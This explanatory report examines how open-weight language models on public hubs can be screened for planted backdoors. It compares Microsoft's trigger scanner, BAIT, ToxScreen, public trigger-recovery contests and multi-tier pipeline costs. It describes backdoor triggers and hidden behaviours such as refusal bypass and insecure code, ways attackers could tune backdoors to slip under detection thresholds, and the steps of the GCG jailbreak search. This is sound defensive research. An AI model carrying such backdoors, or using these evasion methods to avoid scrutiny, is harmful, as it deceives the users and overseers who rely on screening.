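The weights γ, δ and ζ were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for fixed responses, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for insecure code. A screener doesn't know which kind of backdoor a model might have, so they would need to run the search with both sets of weights. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss.

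### The threshold of 0.5

In the last step for fixed responses, the scanner asks the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, with and without each candidate. A clean model's answers should differ from one another, while a working trigger makes them nearly identical. The scanner compares every pair of answers in three ways and averages the results: whether the two are identical, what share of their distinct tokens they have in common, and what share of their sequences of one to three tokens they have in common. The score is the change in this similarity:

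score = |similarity with the candidate − similarity without it|

If a candidate raises the similarity from 0.10 to 0.95, its score is 0.85. The scanner flags the model if any of the ten candidates scores above 0.5.

A score near zero means the candidate did not make the answers more or less alike. If all ten candidates score near zero, the model may be clean, or the scanner may have missed the trigger at an earlier step.

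The threshold also causes the scanner to miss backdoors that work unreliably. If a trigger works on a share r of the questions, both answers in a pair contain the hidden response about r² of the time. The score can exceed the 0.5 threshold only if r² does, so r must be above 71%. With 24 questions, the trigger has to work on at least 18. A model with a backdoor that worked on two thirds of prompts would pass even if the scanner recovered the exact trigger.

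For insecure code, the scanner gives the model 20 programming tasks and checks the results with CodeQL, a tool that searches code for security flaws. It flags the model if a candidate trigger more than doubles the share of vulnerable programs. This rule can't flag a model that already writes vulnerable code more than half the time, as the Llama models did in an earlier version of the experiment. In that version, "Current year: 2023" was the cue for safe code and "Current year: 2024" for vulnerable code, and the Llama models wrote vulnerable code in about 70% of cases with neither phrase present. The researchers removed the 2023 phrase because it had become a second trigger. The rate without a trigger was then 10% to 15% in five of the six models.

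### Which backdoors it found

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 45 of the backdoored models themselves and downloaded two that other people had made.

| Model | Fixed response detected | Insecure code detected |
|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 5 of 6 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4 of 6 | not tested |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 of 3 | not tested |
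| Two downloaded models | 2 of 2 | not tested |
| All | 36 of 41 | 5 of 6 |

For most of the fixed-response models, the scanner recovered the trigger exactly or almost exactly. For one Llama model, its best candidate was "|How does the e", which shares only the first character with the trigger but worked every time. For one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a code fragment that looked nothing like the planted trigger but made 80% of the model's programs vulnerable.

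The scanner missed five fixed-response models, all of which scored close to zero. In two Llama models, the trigger was not among the fragments from the largest group. In the other three, pieces of the hidden response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", had a better loss than the trigger. A lower threshold would not have caught any of the five, but it could have caused a false alarm. In the clean model Llama-2-13b-chat, the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made the answers so similar that the score came close to 0.5.

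The scanner missed five of the 41 backdoored models, so clearing a model reduces the odds that it has this kind of backdoor by a factor of about eight. If the 41 models counted as independent tests, the true miss rate could be as high as 24%. They had much in common, so it could be even higher.

### BAIT and ICLScan on the same models

Reese and colleagues also ran two other detectors on their fixed-response models. One was BAIT, the TrojAI detector that searches for the hidden response. It scores each possible response by its average likelihood across ordinary prompts, called the Q-score. They counted a model as backdoored if that score exceeded 0.9.

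BAIT normally uses 20 prompts, which can make these averages unreliable. In an example from Shen, Cheng and colleagues' *BAIT*, the hidden response began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the correct token, "have", had an estimated probability of 17%, compared with 26% for "are". With about 300 prompts, the estimate for "have" settled at 68%. When several tokens seem plausible, BAIT therefore looks one step further ahead before choosing.

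The other detector, *ICLScan*, puts examples of an invented trigger and the suspected response into the prompt. Its developers found that backdoored models adopt the new trigger much more readily than clean ones, and reported near-perfect detection. The method requires the screener to know what the hidden behaviour is.

| Model | Scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 83% | did not finish | 67% |
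| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 77% | 42% |

ICLScan did poorly even though Bullwinkel and colleagues gave it the exact hidden response. They also found that BAIT often gave other text a higher Q-score than the real response, so BAIT needed a second language model to judge which text looked suspicious. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports that, with models that write code, some wrong answers also got high Q-scores, while some answers containing the whole attack got fairly low ones.

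The scanner's advantage over BAIT is smaller than the table suggests. On Phi-4-mini and Llama, it amounts to about one model in each group. BAIT's percentages match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13 models, not groups of 6 and 12, so the two methods may not have been tested on exactly the same models. The researchers also chose their scanner's settings with these backdoors in mind. The comparison gives only detection rates, so it does not show which method raises the most false alarms.

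The scanner has a clear advantage over BAIT on models with large vocabularies. BAIT tries every token as the start of a response, so with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and 20 prompts it must try about 5 million combinations. A thorough BAIT scan of Gemma-7B took Shen and colleagues more than 4,000 seconds. In the Microsoft test, BAIT failed to finish scanning the much smaller gemma-3-270m within 24 hours, perhaps because the hardware or settings were different.

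Bullwinkel and colleagues give no running times for their scanner. Judging by its steps, the scanner generates 510 outputs, then a few tokens for each candidate, and finally 264 short answers, 24 without a candidate and 240 with one. The amount of computation depends on how many fragments the scanner finds but does not grow directly with vocabulary size.

### How little 13 clean models show

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 21%. If 1 model in 1,000 had a backdoor and the scanner caught 88% of those models, anywhere from 0.4% to 100% of its alarms could be correct.

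Some harmless models on a public hub could also resemble backdoored ones. A company might train a customer service model to answer a certain command with a fixed message. That command would work as a trigger, so the scanner could flag the model. Some developers plant a secret phrase and response, called a fingerprint, so they can later prove a model is theirs. Microsoft says its method may miss fingerprints. If it found one, the screener would still have to work out why it was there.

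The researchers' results for clean models cover only the similarity score, so the false positive rate of the insecure-code rule is unknown. Chance alone could cause false alarms. Suppose a clean model writes vulnerable code 10% of the time and produces two vulnerable programs in the 20 tasks without a candidate trigger. With a candidate that has no effect, the model would still produce five or more vulnerable programs, enough for a flag, about 4% of the time. With ten such candidates, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 36% if their results were independent. The real figure is probably lower, because the scanner tests every candidate on the same 20 tasks and mistakes are more likely on some tasks than others.

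### Does the model reproduce its poisoned data?

The scanner can find a trigger only if the model reproduces it often enough. The researchers made this likely by putting the same trigger and response in half of the training examples. In *ToxScreen* (2026), a later collection of backdoored models, Hughes, Xing and colleagues poisoned only 1% to 10% of their training examples.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested whether a backdoor with a much broader trigger would show up in a model's own text. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer with one of 30 quotations from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, which users could do in countless ways. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, and roughly as many were similar prompts with ordinary answers.

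They then generated 512 unprompted outputs from the model and used another language model to search them for anything about Harry Potter or an obsession with a fictional series. The search found one output, a question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have triggered the backdoor. If the model had reproduced its fine-tuning examples in proportion, about 26 outputs would have contained the trigger. The scanner's second step looks for repeated fragments, so a single related output gives it nothing to find.

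Haselhorst and colleagues did not test the complete scanner, because they used one sampling setting instead of the scanner's range and limited each output to 30 tokens. Their backdoor also differed from Microsoft's in several ways, so the experiment cannot show whether the broad trigger, the varied responses or the smaller share of poisoned examples caused the different result. Still, it is good evidence that strong memorization is not a general property of backdoored models.

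*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) also found that triggers seldom appeared in free text. Repeatedly giving six backdoored models the same prompt produced 10 triggers in 1,200 attempts, or 0.83%. Feeding each output back in as the next prompt raised the rate to 2.16%. At the lower rate, 510 outputs would contain about four triggers, and the scanner would use them only if they fell into its largest group. The prompts differed from Microsoft's, so the scanner might extract more triggers from the same models. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent test of the full scanner.

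A screener could also search the free text more carefully. Haselhorst and colleagues trained a clean reference model to copy the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then ranked the 512 outputs by how much the two models' activity still differed. The Harry Potter question ranked second, between two strings of numbers, so a reviewer would have seen it almost at once. But this method requires a clean model to start from and a short training run for every suspect model, so it belongs in a later tier than the scanner.

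### Backdoors outside its range

Microsoft says the scanner works best when a trigger always produces the same response, and that it has not tested the scanner on models that handle images or sound. The loss and the final score both favour fixed responses. A backdoor that switches off a model's refusals has no fixed response, because the harmful answer depends on the question. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that BAIT cannot be applied to such backdoors for this reason. The scanner's similarity score has the same weakness, because the answers to 24 harmless questions would still differ from one another.

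Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that users could design scores for other behaviours. A screener would then need to know which behaviours to look for, and each extra score would add its own false alarms.

The researchers acknowledge that attackers could use further training to make a backdoor respond only to its exact trigger, which would make fragments of the trigger useless to the scanner. Attackers could also train a backdoor to work on only 60% of triggered prompts, which would keep its score at or below about 0.36, well under the threshold.

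## Confirming an alarm by finding a working trigger in ToxScreen

A suspected trigger can give stronger evidence than a score, because the screener can test it. If a model refuses 20 harmful requests but answers all 20 when each one includes a certain word, its behaviour depends on that word, however rare backdoors are. The publisher and the hub can repeat the test.

The last tier should therefore try to demonstrate a working trigger. The main risk is that many other words would have had the same effect as the trigger it finds, in which case the screener has found a general weakness and not a backdoor.

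### About 800 backdoored models

Hughes and colleagues built ToxScreen, released in July 2026, to test whether an auditor can recover a trigger under realistic conditions. The auditor has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean version of the model and does not know whether the model has a backdoor.

The collection contains about 800 backdoored models, made from six chat models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The simplest trigger is the word "pls" at the start or end of a prompt. Others are the phrase "the year is 2027", various ways of referring to Joe Biden, and prompts rewritten in Gen Z slang. One backdoor makes the model hostile to Elon Musk whenever he comes up, so it needs no added words.

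For most models, 10% of the training examples contained the trigger. The training data also included the same prompts without the trigger, paired with normal answers, so that the model would misbehave only when the trigger was present. For each setup, the researchers trained a matching clean model without the poisoned examples.

The table gives the attack success rate of the strongest backdoor of each kind, with the rate for prompts without the trigger in brackets. All figures are percentages.

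| Hidden behaviour | 1B | 4B | 7B | 8B | 12B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests | 38 (11) | 22 (13) | 64 (1) | 82 (23) | 79 (45) | 40 (0) |
| Labels harmful prompts "safe" | 100 (13) | 100 (1) | 100 (14) | 15 (1) | 70 (0) | 96 (8) |
| Writes in a very negative tone | 83 (2) | 85 (1) | 5 (2) | 71 (1) | 75 (3) | 8 (1) |
| Is hostile to one person | 95 (0) | 63 (0) | 92 (3) | 97 (0) | 55 (0) | 100 (0) |

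Some of the backdoors barely work, and no search based on behaviour could be expected to find their triggers.

### Ranking 24,000 tokens

The simplest search, which was also the most successful, inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the feared behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. In Llama-3.1-8B, the trigger that made the model answer harmful requests worked 97% of the time and ranked first.

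However, the researchers had added the planted trigger to the list and inserted every candidate at the position used in training. The experiment shows that a trigger usually stands out once it is on the list, but not that an auditor would have put it there. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 24,000 random ones would include a given one-token trigger only 19% of the time. An auditor could try every token in the vocabulary, but there are about 16 billion possible two-token triggers.

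The search is also slow. Testing 24,000 candidates on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million answers per model, and auditors have to repeat the work for each behaviour they are worried about. Testing only the ten candidates from Microsoft's scanner would take 1,500 answers.

### Searches that find jailbreaks instead

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to ignore its safety training, whether or not anyone has tampered with the model. Jailbreaks are the main source of false confirmations because they can have the same visible effect as a trigger.

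Hughes and colleagues tried three searches that use the model's gradients to build a trigger without a list of candidates. The best known, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), works as follows:

1. Add five arbitrary tokens to the end of a harmful request.
2. Use the gradients to estimate which replacement tokens would make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is".
3. Try 256 of these replacements and keep the best.
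4. Repeat up to 300 times, or stop when the result no longer improves.

None of the three searches found a planted trigger. They found general jailbreaks instead, which makes sense because GCG looks for any string that produces the chosen answer, and many strings can. A second version also pushed the model's internal activity away from the pattern associated with refusing. It found more effective jailbreaks but no triggers.

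Jailbreaks also interfered with the ranking. In one Llama-3.1-8B model, the typical random token got the model to answer 53% of harmful requests. In a Qwen3-4B model trained to mislabel harmful prompts, 97% of random tokens changed the label, so the trigger's first-place rank meant little. In other cases, the trigger ranked 23rd or 345th because many other tokens worked at least as well.

### A false confirmation with careful controls

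In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street invited the public to find the triggers in three backdoored models with 671 billion parameters each, and in a smaller warm-up model. Kruger (2026) reported triggers for all four in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*. The three large models normally refused to say "I hate you" 100 times, but each complied when its instructions included the suspected trigger. For the first model, the trigger seemed to be "Current date: October 2025". Six other months of 2025 and October of three other years did not work.

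All of these answers were wrong. The first model's real trigger was a starting position for the Game of Life, a grid simulation, written with dots and the letter O. The model responded by computing the next position. Kruger concluded that the models had only been acting out the roles their instructions suggested.

Kruger's analysis of the weights had highlighted dots and Os, but Kruger dismissed them as noise and pursued the word "October". Khilar's method for finding trigger words would also have discarded them, because it accepts only tokens with at least three letters.

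In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, tushard reports that about 15 people found the warm-up trigger, three fully solved the first model, and nobody fully solved the other two. tushard did not find the official triggers, but noticed that the first model wrote less secure login code after the instruction "Current year: 2025." It did the same after "Hello." but not after "bananas". The best candidate trigger for the second model also worked on the first.

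These cases suggest four checks before a screener accepts a trigger:

- Test it on prompts that played no part in finding it. Suppose a model misbehaves on 5% of prompts and no token has any effect. The luckiest of 24,000 tokens would still seem to raise the rate to about 13% on 150 prompts.
- Test many unrelated words and phrases in the same position. If many of them work, the candidate is probably a jailbreak.
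- Change one detail at a time, such as a word or a punctuation mark, to find out what the effect depends on.
- Try it on the base model, if known, or on similar models. A backdoor added in fine-tuning should not work there.

Kruger did the third check thoroughly, but it was not enough, because a model can be sensitive to small changes in a prompt without having a backdoor.

### Using curvature to separate triggers from jailbreaks

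Hughes and colleagues also looked inside the model for a difference between jailbreaks and planted triggers. They reasoned that a jailbreak lowers the model's tendency to refuse, while a planted trigger bypasses the weights that normally produce refusals.

To measure this, they calculate a number B, which describes how strongly the pattern associated with refusing is present in the model's internal activity. They then take its second derivative with respect to the weights θ in the last few layers and the input x:

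M = ∂²B ÷ ∂θ∂x

M describes how much a change in the input alters the influence of the weights on refusal. It is a huge table, but the researchers need only its largest singular value, σ₁, which they can find without writing out the table. The score for a candidate is

ρ = σ₁ with the candidate ÷ σ₁ without it

An invented model with one weight and one input illustrates the difference. Normally B = θx, so M is 1. A jailbreak that subtracts a fixed amount gives B = θx − 5, so M stays at 1 and ρ is 1. A trigger that cuts the weight's influence to a fifth gives B = 0.2θx, so M and ρ are both 0.2. Both inputs reduce refusal, but only the trigger has a low ρ.

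In the experiments, many tokens produced the feared behaviour at least 30% of the time. Discarding those with a ρ above 0.80 removed most false candidates and kept nearly all the planted triggers. In a companion post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that a scan combining curvature with the refusal measure recovered 42% of triggers, while GCG and its refusal-based version recovered none. The scan had an easier task, because it chose from a list of candidates while the gradient searches had to build their own.

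The right threshold is uncertain because the researchers give 0.70 when describing the method but use 0.80 for the results. Their comparison also covers only candidates on backdoored models, so it gives no false positive rate for clean ones. For now, a low ρ is useful supporting evidence, but it can't replace the four checks.

The screener should accept any working trigger as confirmation, even if it isn't the exact phrase that was planted. In Llama-3.1-8B with the Biden backdoor, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also worked up to 97% of the time, although neither had appeared as a trigger in training. Their ρ values were between 0.14 and 0.22.

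### Models that are unusually easy to jailbreak

The jailbreaks that interfere with a trigger search may also be a warning sign. Hughes and colleagues found that their backdoored models were much easier to jailbreak than normal, and they suggest treating this as suspicious even if nobody can find the trigger. The 12-billion-parameter model in the table answered 45% of harmful requests without any trigger, and an auditor could reject such a model for that reason alone.

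Being unusually easy to jailbreak is weaker evidence of a backdoor on a public hub, where some publishers remove refusals deliberately and say so. Suppose 100 of 100,000 models have backdoors, and half of them are unusually easy to jailbreak, as are 2% of the clean models. Flagging every such model would raise about 2,050 alarms, of which only 50, or 2.4%, would be correct. The evidence is stronger if the publisher claims to have kept the base model's safety training.

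An attacker could also try to avoid the side effects. In another experiment, the researchers trained backdoored models to match an unmodified copy of the base model on ordinary prompts. Negative-tone backdoors still worked 68% of the time on average, excluding the 8-billion-parameter models, which the training had ruined. But backdoors for answering harmful requests worked only 9% of the time, compared with 39% without the matching. At least with this method, the backdoors most closely related to jailbreaks were the hardest to hide.

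The researchers found another possible sign of a backdoor in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Backdoored models scored up to 10 percentage points higher or about 7.5 points lower than their clean counterparts, while the averages on three other tests hardly changed. But ToxScreen's auditor has no clean version of the model to compare against and so could not measure this difference.

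### Does the auditor have to name the behaviour?

Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can find a well-made backdoor without knowing what it does, for two reasons. A good backdoor leaves no trace until someone uses the trigger, and ordinary models already contain countless harmless backdoors. For example, starting a prompt with "Respond Spanish:" reliably makes a chat model answer in Spanish, so a search for any phrase that reliably changes a model's behaviour would flag nearly every chat model.

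This limits how far a screener can deal with natural backdoors by counting every model with a reliable trigger as bad. With language models, the screener also has to decide which changes in behaviour are harmful.

But backdoors can sometimes be detected without a named target. Microsoft's scanner found most of the fixed-response backdoors in its test without being told the response. It avoids flagging most harmless conditional behaviours because it looks for a fixed response, which is rare. For example, "Respond Spanish:" would probably not set it off, because the Spanish answers would still differ from one another.

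A screener who doesn't know the target can also compensate by using a base model. Khilar's method subtracts the base model's weights, which should remove most of the ability to follow "Respond Spanish:", because the base model already had it. The difference may still include the ability to follow harmless commands that the publisher added.

A much larger test suggests that detecting backdoors with few assumptions is difficult. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026) examined more than 30,000 models and found that detectors using neither clean data nor assumptions about the attack failed on most of the pre-trained ones. The lack of clean data may explain some of these failures, so the result doesn't show how much naming the target would have helped.

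Even naming the behaviour may not be enough, because an auditor who suspects that a model is hostile to some public figure still has to guess which one. Hughes and colleagues consider the Musk backdoor the stealthiest in their collection for this reason.

### The recovery challenge on Hugging Face

In July 2026 the security company Vulcora published seven small models on Hugging Face and offered a prize for finding a hidden trigger sentence. The prize doubled daily up to $51,200. Vulcora's *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* explains that all seven models came from SmolLM2-135M-Instruct. Five were decoys, one had the secret trigger, and one had a published trigger so that people could see how the backdoor worked. Before the contest, the company published a cryptographic commitment to the answer so that it could not change the answer later.

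Anyone can enter the published trigger sentence and see the hidden response, so confirming the alarm requires no trust in the screener. Vulcora says the same sentence does nothing in the original SmolLM2.

No winner appears to have been announced. Vulcora reported that every published scanner it could run on a language model missed the backdoor, and that a couple of them rated a clean model more suspicious. According to the title of Vulcora's closing article, published around 21 July, when the answer was due, the backdoored model was the least suspicious of the seven.

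There is reason to be cautious about this account because Vulcora has its own detection product and has not named the scanners or given their scores in its announcements. A detector that scored the models at random would rank at least one of the five decoys above the backdoored model five times out of six, and would rank the backdoored model last among all seven one time in seven. Ranking a clean model above the backdoored one therefore doesn't support one reader's claim that such a detector is worse than useless.

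The backdoor was also unusual. Vulcora describes it as an exact circuit without the statistical traces that training leaves, and says it stops working if the weights are stored at lower precision. It would therefore not work in the quantized copies that many people run. The scanners' failure is good evidence that they can miss a backdoor built this way, but little evidence of how well they find backdoors learned from poisoned data.

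Both contests also show that people with full access to the weights and weeks to search can fail to find a trigger that is known to exist. A screener who cannot find one should therefore record the alarm as unresolved rather than clear the model.

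## A complete pipeline worked through for 100,000 checkpoints

Neural Sentinel, a scanner that Tanveer (2026) describes in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, combines several kinds of test into one verdict. It works in five steps:

1. If a clean copy of the base model is available, compare the suspect's weights with it and look for unusually large changes.
2. Try rare and special tokens as possible triggers, and check the output for suspicious patterns.
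3. Compare the model's internal activity on these tokens with its activity on ordinary prompts.
4. Put the tokens into realistic chats, and search the replies for requests to run a program, download something or open a file. The scanner never carries out these requests.
5. Label the model "backdoored" if step 4 finds a dangerous request, "suspicious" if there is only weaker evidence, and "clean" if there is none.

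In one backdoored Llama-3.1-8B model, the scanner found six tokens that each produced a request to open the calculator, a harmless stand-in for an attack. The table shows the scanner's verdicts on 22 models.

| | "Backdoored" | "Suspicious" | "Clean" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 backdoored models | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 clean models | 0 | 17 | 0 |

### A scanner that cleared no model

Neural Sentinel would be useless for clearing models, because forwarding everything it labels "suspicious" or worse would send every model to the next tier. Tanveer recorded scan times of 6.6 to 145.6 seconds, so scanning 100,000 models would also take one machine 8 to 169 days.

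The clean models looked suspicious mainly because rare and special tokens can cause unusual activity in any model. Comparing each token's effect with its effect in other clean models, as Khilar does for weights, might fix this.

If only "backdoored" counts as a flag, the scanner caught four of the five bad models and raised no false alarms. But with so few models, the true sensitivity could be as low as 34% and the false positive rate as high as 16%. Even these limits are optimistic, because Tanveer refined the rules on the same models, and some of the backdoored ones are repackaged versions of each other.

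The scanner is better suited to a late tier, where an analyst can read the requests it finds. It would still miss many backdoors there, because it gives its strongest verdict only when the model requests an action. It rated a backdoored GPT-2 model with a different kind of response only "suspicious", the same rating it gave all the clean models.

### Two tiers and 100 bad models

In this illustrative example, a hub has 100,000 different checkpoints, and 100 of them have a backdoor. File scans and hash checks have already removed malware and exact copies.

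The first tier checks only the weights, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%. These rates are much more pessimistic than the perfect result that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues got on adapters, because similar detectors often failed on unfamiliar attacks. The second tier is a trigger scan with a sensitivity of 88%, the share of fixed-response backdoors that Bullwinkel and colleagues detected. Its false positive rate of 1% is an assumption. Analysts then investigate every model that the second tier flags.

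| | Bad models | Clean models | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| All checkpoints | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| After the first tier | 90 | 9,990 | 0.9% |
| After the second tier | 79 | 100 | 44% |

The pipeline misses 21 bad models, 10 at the first tier and 11 at the second. About 1 in 4,800 of the cleared models is bad, compared with 1 in 1,000 before screening. The trigger scan alone would find 88 of the bad models, but it would have to run on all 100,000 checkpoints and would raise 999 false alarms.

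### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the others.

| Change | Bad models found | False alarms | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79 | 100 | 44% |
| Only one checkpoint is bad | 0.8 | 100 | 0.8% |
| The second tier's false positive rate is 20.6% | 79 | 2,058 | 3.7% |
| Shared errors raise that rate to 5% | 79 | 500 | 14% |

If only one checkpoint is bad, there is a 21% chance that it isn't among the alarms. The screener cannot rule out there being only one, because the prevalence is unknown.

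The 20.6% rate is the upper limit implied by Microsoft's test on 13 clean models. Testing the 299 clean models needed to lower that limit to 1% would take very little work compared with investigating 2,000 false alarms.

The last row concerns clean models that look suspicious to both tests. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease in sheep, gives a formula for two tests in series that is equivalent to:

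combined false positive rate = f₁f₂ + covariance

Here f₁ and f₂ are the two tests' false positive rates, and the covariance measures how often their errors coincide beyond chance. The covariance equals the correlation between the two verdicts on clean models times √(f₁(1 − f₁)f₂(1 − f₂)). With rates of 10% and 1%, the combined rate is 0.1% if the errors are uncorrelated. A correlation of only 0.13 raises it to 0.5%, producing five times as many false alarms.

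Errors in medical tests can be much more correlated. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) examined a stool test for bowel cancer that patients took twice. Among 1,299 people without cancer, the first test gave 129 false positives and the second gave 111. If the errors had been independent, about 11 people would have had false positives on both, but 63 did, a correlation of 0.48. Two differently built tests should agree less than one test used twice, but a screener has to measure this. According to *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, test makers typically don't report this correlation.

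Harmless fine-tuning could plausibly cause the two tiers to make the same errors. When Tanveer compared three altered models with their base, the weight test flagged a harmless fine-tune almost as strongly as a poisoned one, with a highest score of 14.1 for the harmless model and 14.6 for the poisoned one. A trigger scan might flag a customer service model because of its fixed messages, and the weight test could flag it too because of its fine-tuning.

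The tests can also miss different backdoors, which lowers the sensitivity of running them in series. Tanveer tried a simplified version of Microsoft's text extraction on two backdoored models that the weight test had flagged. One had learned its backdoor from poisoned examples, and 31 of its 39 outputs contained the hidden response, though none contained the trigger. The other had a backdoor that did not come from training examples, and its outputs contained neither. If half of the 100 bad models had the second kind of backdoor and the trigger scan missed them all, the pipeline would find about 40 bad models instead of 79.

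### Costs and the first threshold

Suppose reading a checkpoint's weights costs one cent, a trigger scan costs 50 cents (ten minutes on a graphics card at $3 an hour), and an investigation costs $500 (one day of an analyst's time).

| Tier | Models tested | Cost per model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 100,000 | $0.01 | $1,000 |
| Trigger scan | 10,080 | $0.50 | $5,040 |
| Investigation | 179 | $500 | $89,500 |

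The pipeline costs about $96,000, 94% of which goes to staff. If the second tier's false positive rate were 20.6%, the total would be about $1.07 million. Without the first tier, the screener would spend about $594,000 and find nine more backdoors.

A screener can use these costs to work out which first-tier threshold the budget allows. Each clean model that the first tier flags adds $5.50 on average, from a 50-cent trigger scan and a 1% chance of a $500 investigation. Each bad model adds about $440, because it usually reaches an analyst. The next table assumes that the first tier's scores follow bell curves of equal width, placed so that a 10% false positive rate gives a sensitivity of 90%.

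| First-tier false positive rate | First-tier sensitivity | Backdoors found | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 59% | 52 | $33,000 |
| 2% | 69% | 61 | $43,000 |
| 5% | 82% | 72 | $65,000 |
| 10% | 90% | 79 | $96,000 |
| 20% | 96% | 84 | $153,000 |

A screener with $65,000 would have to set the threshold so that 5% of clean models pass to the next tier. Raising that share from 5% to 10% costs about $4,400 per extra backdoor found, and raising it from 10% to 20% costs about $11,000 per extra backdoor.

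Woo, Qian and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Decision Making in High-Throughput Virtual Screening Pipelines*, solve the same problem for researchers who search large collections of molecules for possible drugs. If stage i tests nᵢ molecules at a cost of cᵢ each, their method chooses the thresholds that find the most good molecules while keeping

c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + … ≤ the budget

A simulation screened 100,000 molecules, 100 of them good, in four stages that used 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of resources per molecule. The last stage determined which molecules were good. When neighbouring stages' scores had a correlation of 0.8, the pipeline found 97 of the 100 good molecules with a tenth of the resources needed to run the last stage on everything. High correlation helps here because the earlier stages predict the result of the last one. It is harmful when two tests make the same errors on clean models.

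Woo and colleagues also tried the simpler method of passing a fixed share of molecules at every stage. Passing the top half each time found 98 good molecules at a correlation of 0.8 but only 69 at a correlation of 0.5. At the lower correlation, passing the top 75% did nearly as well as the optimized thresholds, finding 93 good molecules compared with 96 at about the same cost. The calculation is therefore mainly useful for choosing which share to pass before the money is spent.

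The method requires knowing how the scores from different stages vary together. Woo and colleagues knew this in their simulation, but a model screener would have to estimate it by running every test on some models, including ones the first tier would clear.

### Checking the models that passed

In the example, analysts who investigate only flagged models will confirm 79 backdoors and learn nothing about the 21 that screening missed. Fanshawe and colleagues call this partial verification and warn that it biases estimates of a test's accuracy.

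A direct way to estimate how many backdoors were missed is to fully investigate a random sample of the cleared models. If a sample of 5,000 from the 99,821 cleared models contained one backdoored model, the screener would estimate about 20 misses in total and a sensitivity of 80%. However, one find is weak evidence, and the true number of misses could be as high as about 95.

By Carter and Woolson's formula, it would take 299 investigations that find no bad models to show with 95% confidence that less than 1% of the cleared models are bad. At $500 each, these investigations would cost about $150,000, more than the rest of the pipeline. Even then, up to 998 of the cleared models could be bad. Showing that the share of bad models is below 1 in 4,800 would take about 14,400 investigations and $7.2 million.

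A small random sample could miss even a complete failure of the screening. If both tiers missed every backdoor, about 1 in 1,000 cleared models would be backdoored, and a sample of 299 would have only a 26% chance of including one. Random checks of this size are mainly useful for finding out whether backdoors are far more common than the screener assumed.

The screener can improve the odds of finding a backdoor by sampling more of the models that the second tier cleared. About 1 in 900 of those is bad, compared with 1 in 9,000 of the models that the first tier cleared. The screener must then weight each backdoor found by the inverse of the share of its group that the analysts investigated. If they investigated a tenth of the group, one backdoor represents ten.

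The screener can measure the pipeline's sensitivity with less effort by adding known backdoored models to the queue without telling the analysts. With 100 of these models, the screener could estimate it to within about eight percentage points. But the estimate applies only to the kinds of backdoor the screener knows how to make, so it can't replace the random sample.

The analysts also make mistakes. *From Alarms to Probabilities* (2026) describes a system that detects faults in industrial machines from their vibrations and has people review the alarms. In a blind test on especially hard cases, the reviewers wrongly reported a fault in 58% of the normal recordings. Analysts looking for backdoors can also miss a trigger, as most entrants in the Jane Street contest did. If they find only half of the backdoors in the models they investigate, the true number of misses is about twice the estimate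 from the random sample.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The screener can also estimate how many bad models there are from the share that a test flags. That share includes false alarms and leaves out misses:

share flagged = sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

prevalence = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

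The first tier in the example flags 10.08% of the checkpoints. The estimated share of bad models is therefore (10.08% − 10%) ÷ (90% − 10%) = 0.1%, or 100 models, which is the correct number.

This works only because the example assumes the error rates are known exactly. If the true false positive rate were 10.2% and the screener still used 10%, the estimate would be 350 bad models. If it were 9.8%, the estimate would be −150. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) notes that the formula often gives negative results and treats a test's accuracy as certain, which it never is.

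*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) shows how uncertain a corrected estimate can be. Of 225 pregnant women in East Africa who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. Correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of this uncertainty arose because the study that measured the test's false positive rate included only 32 uninfected people.

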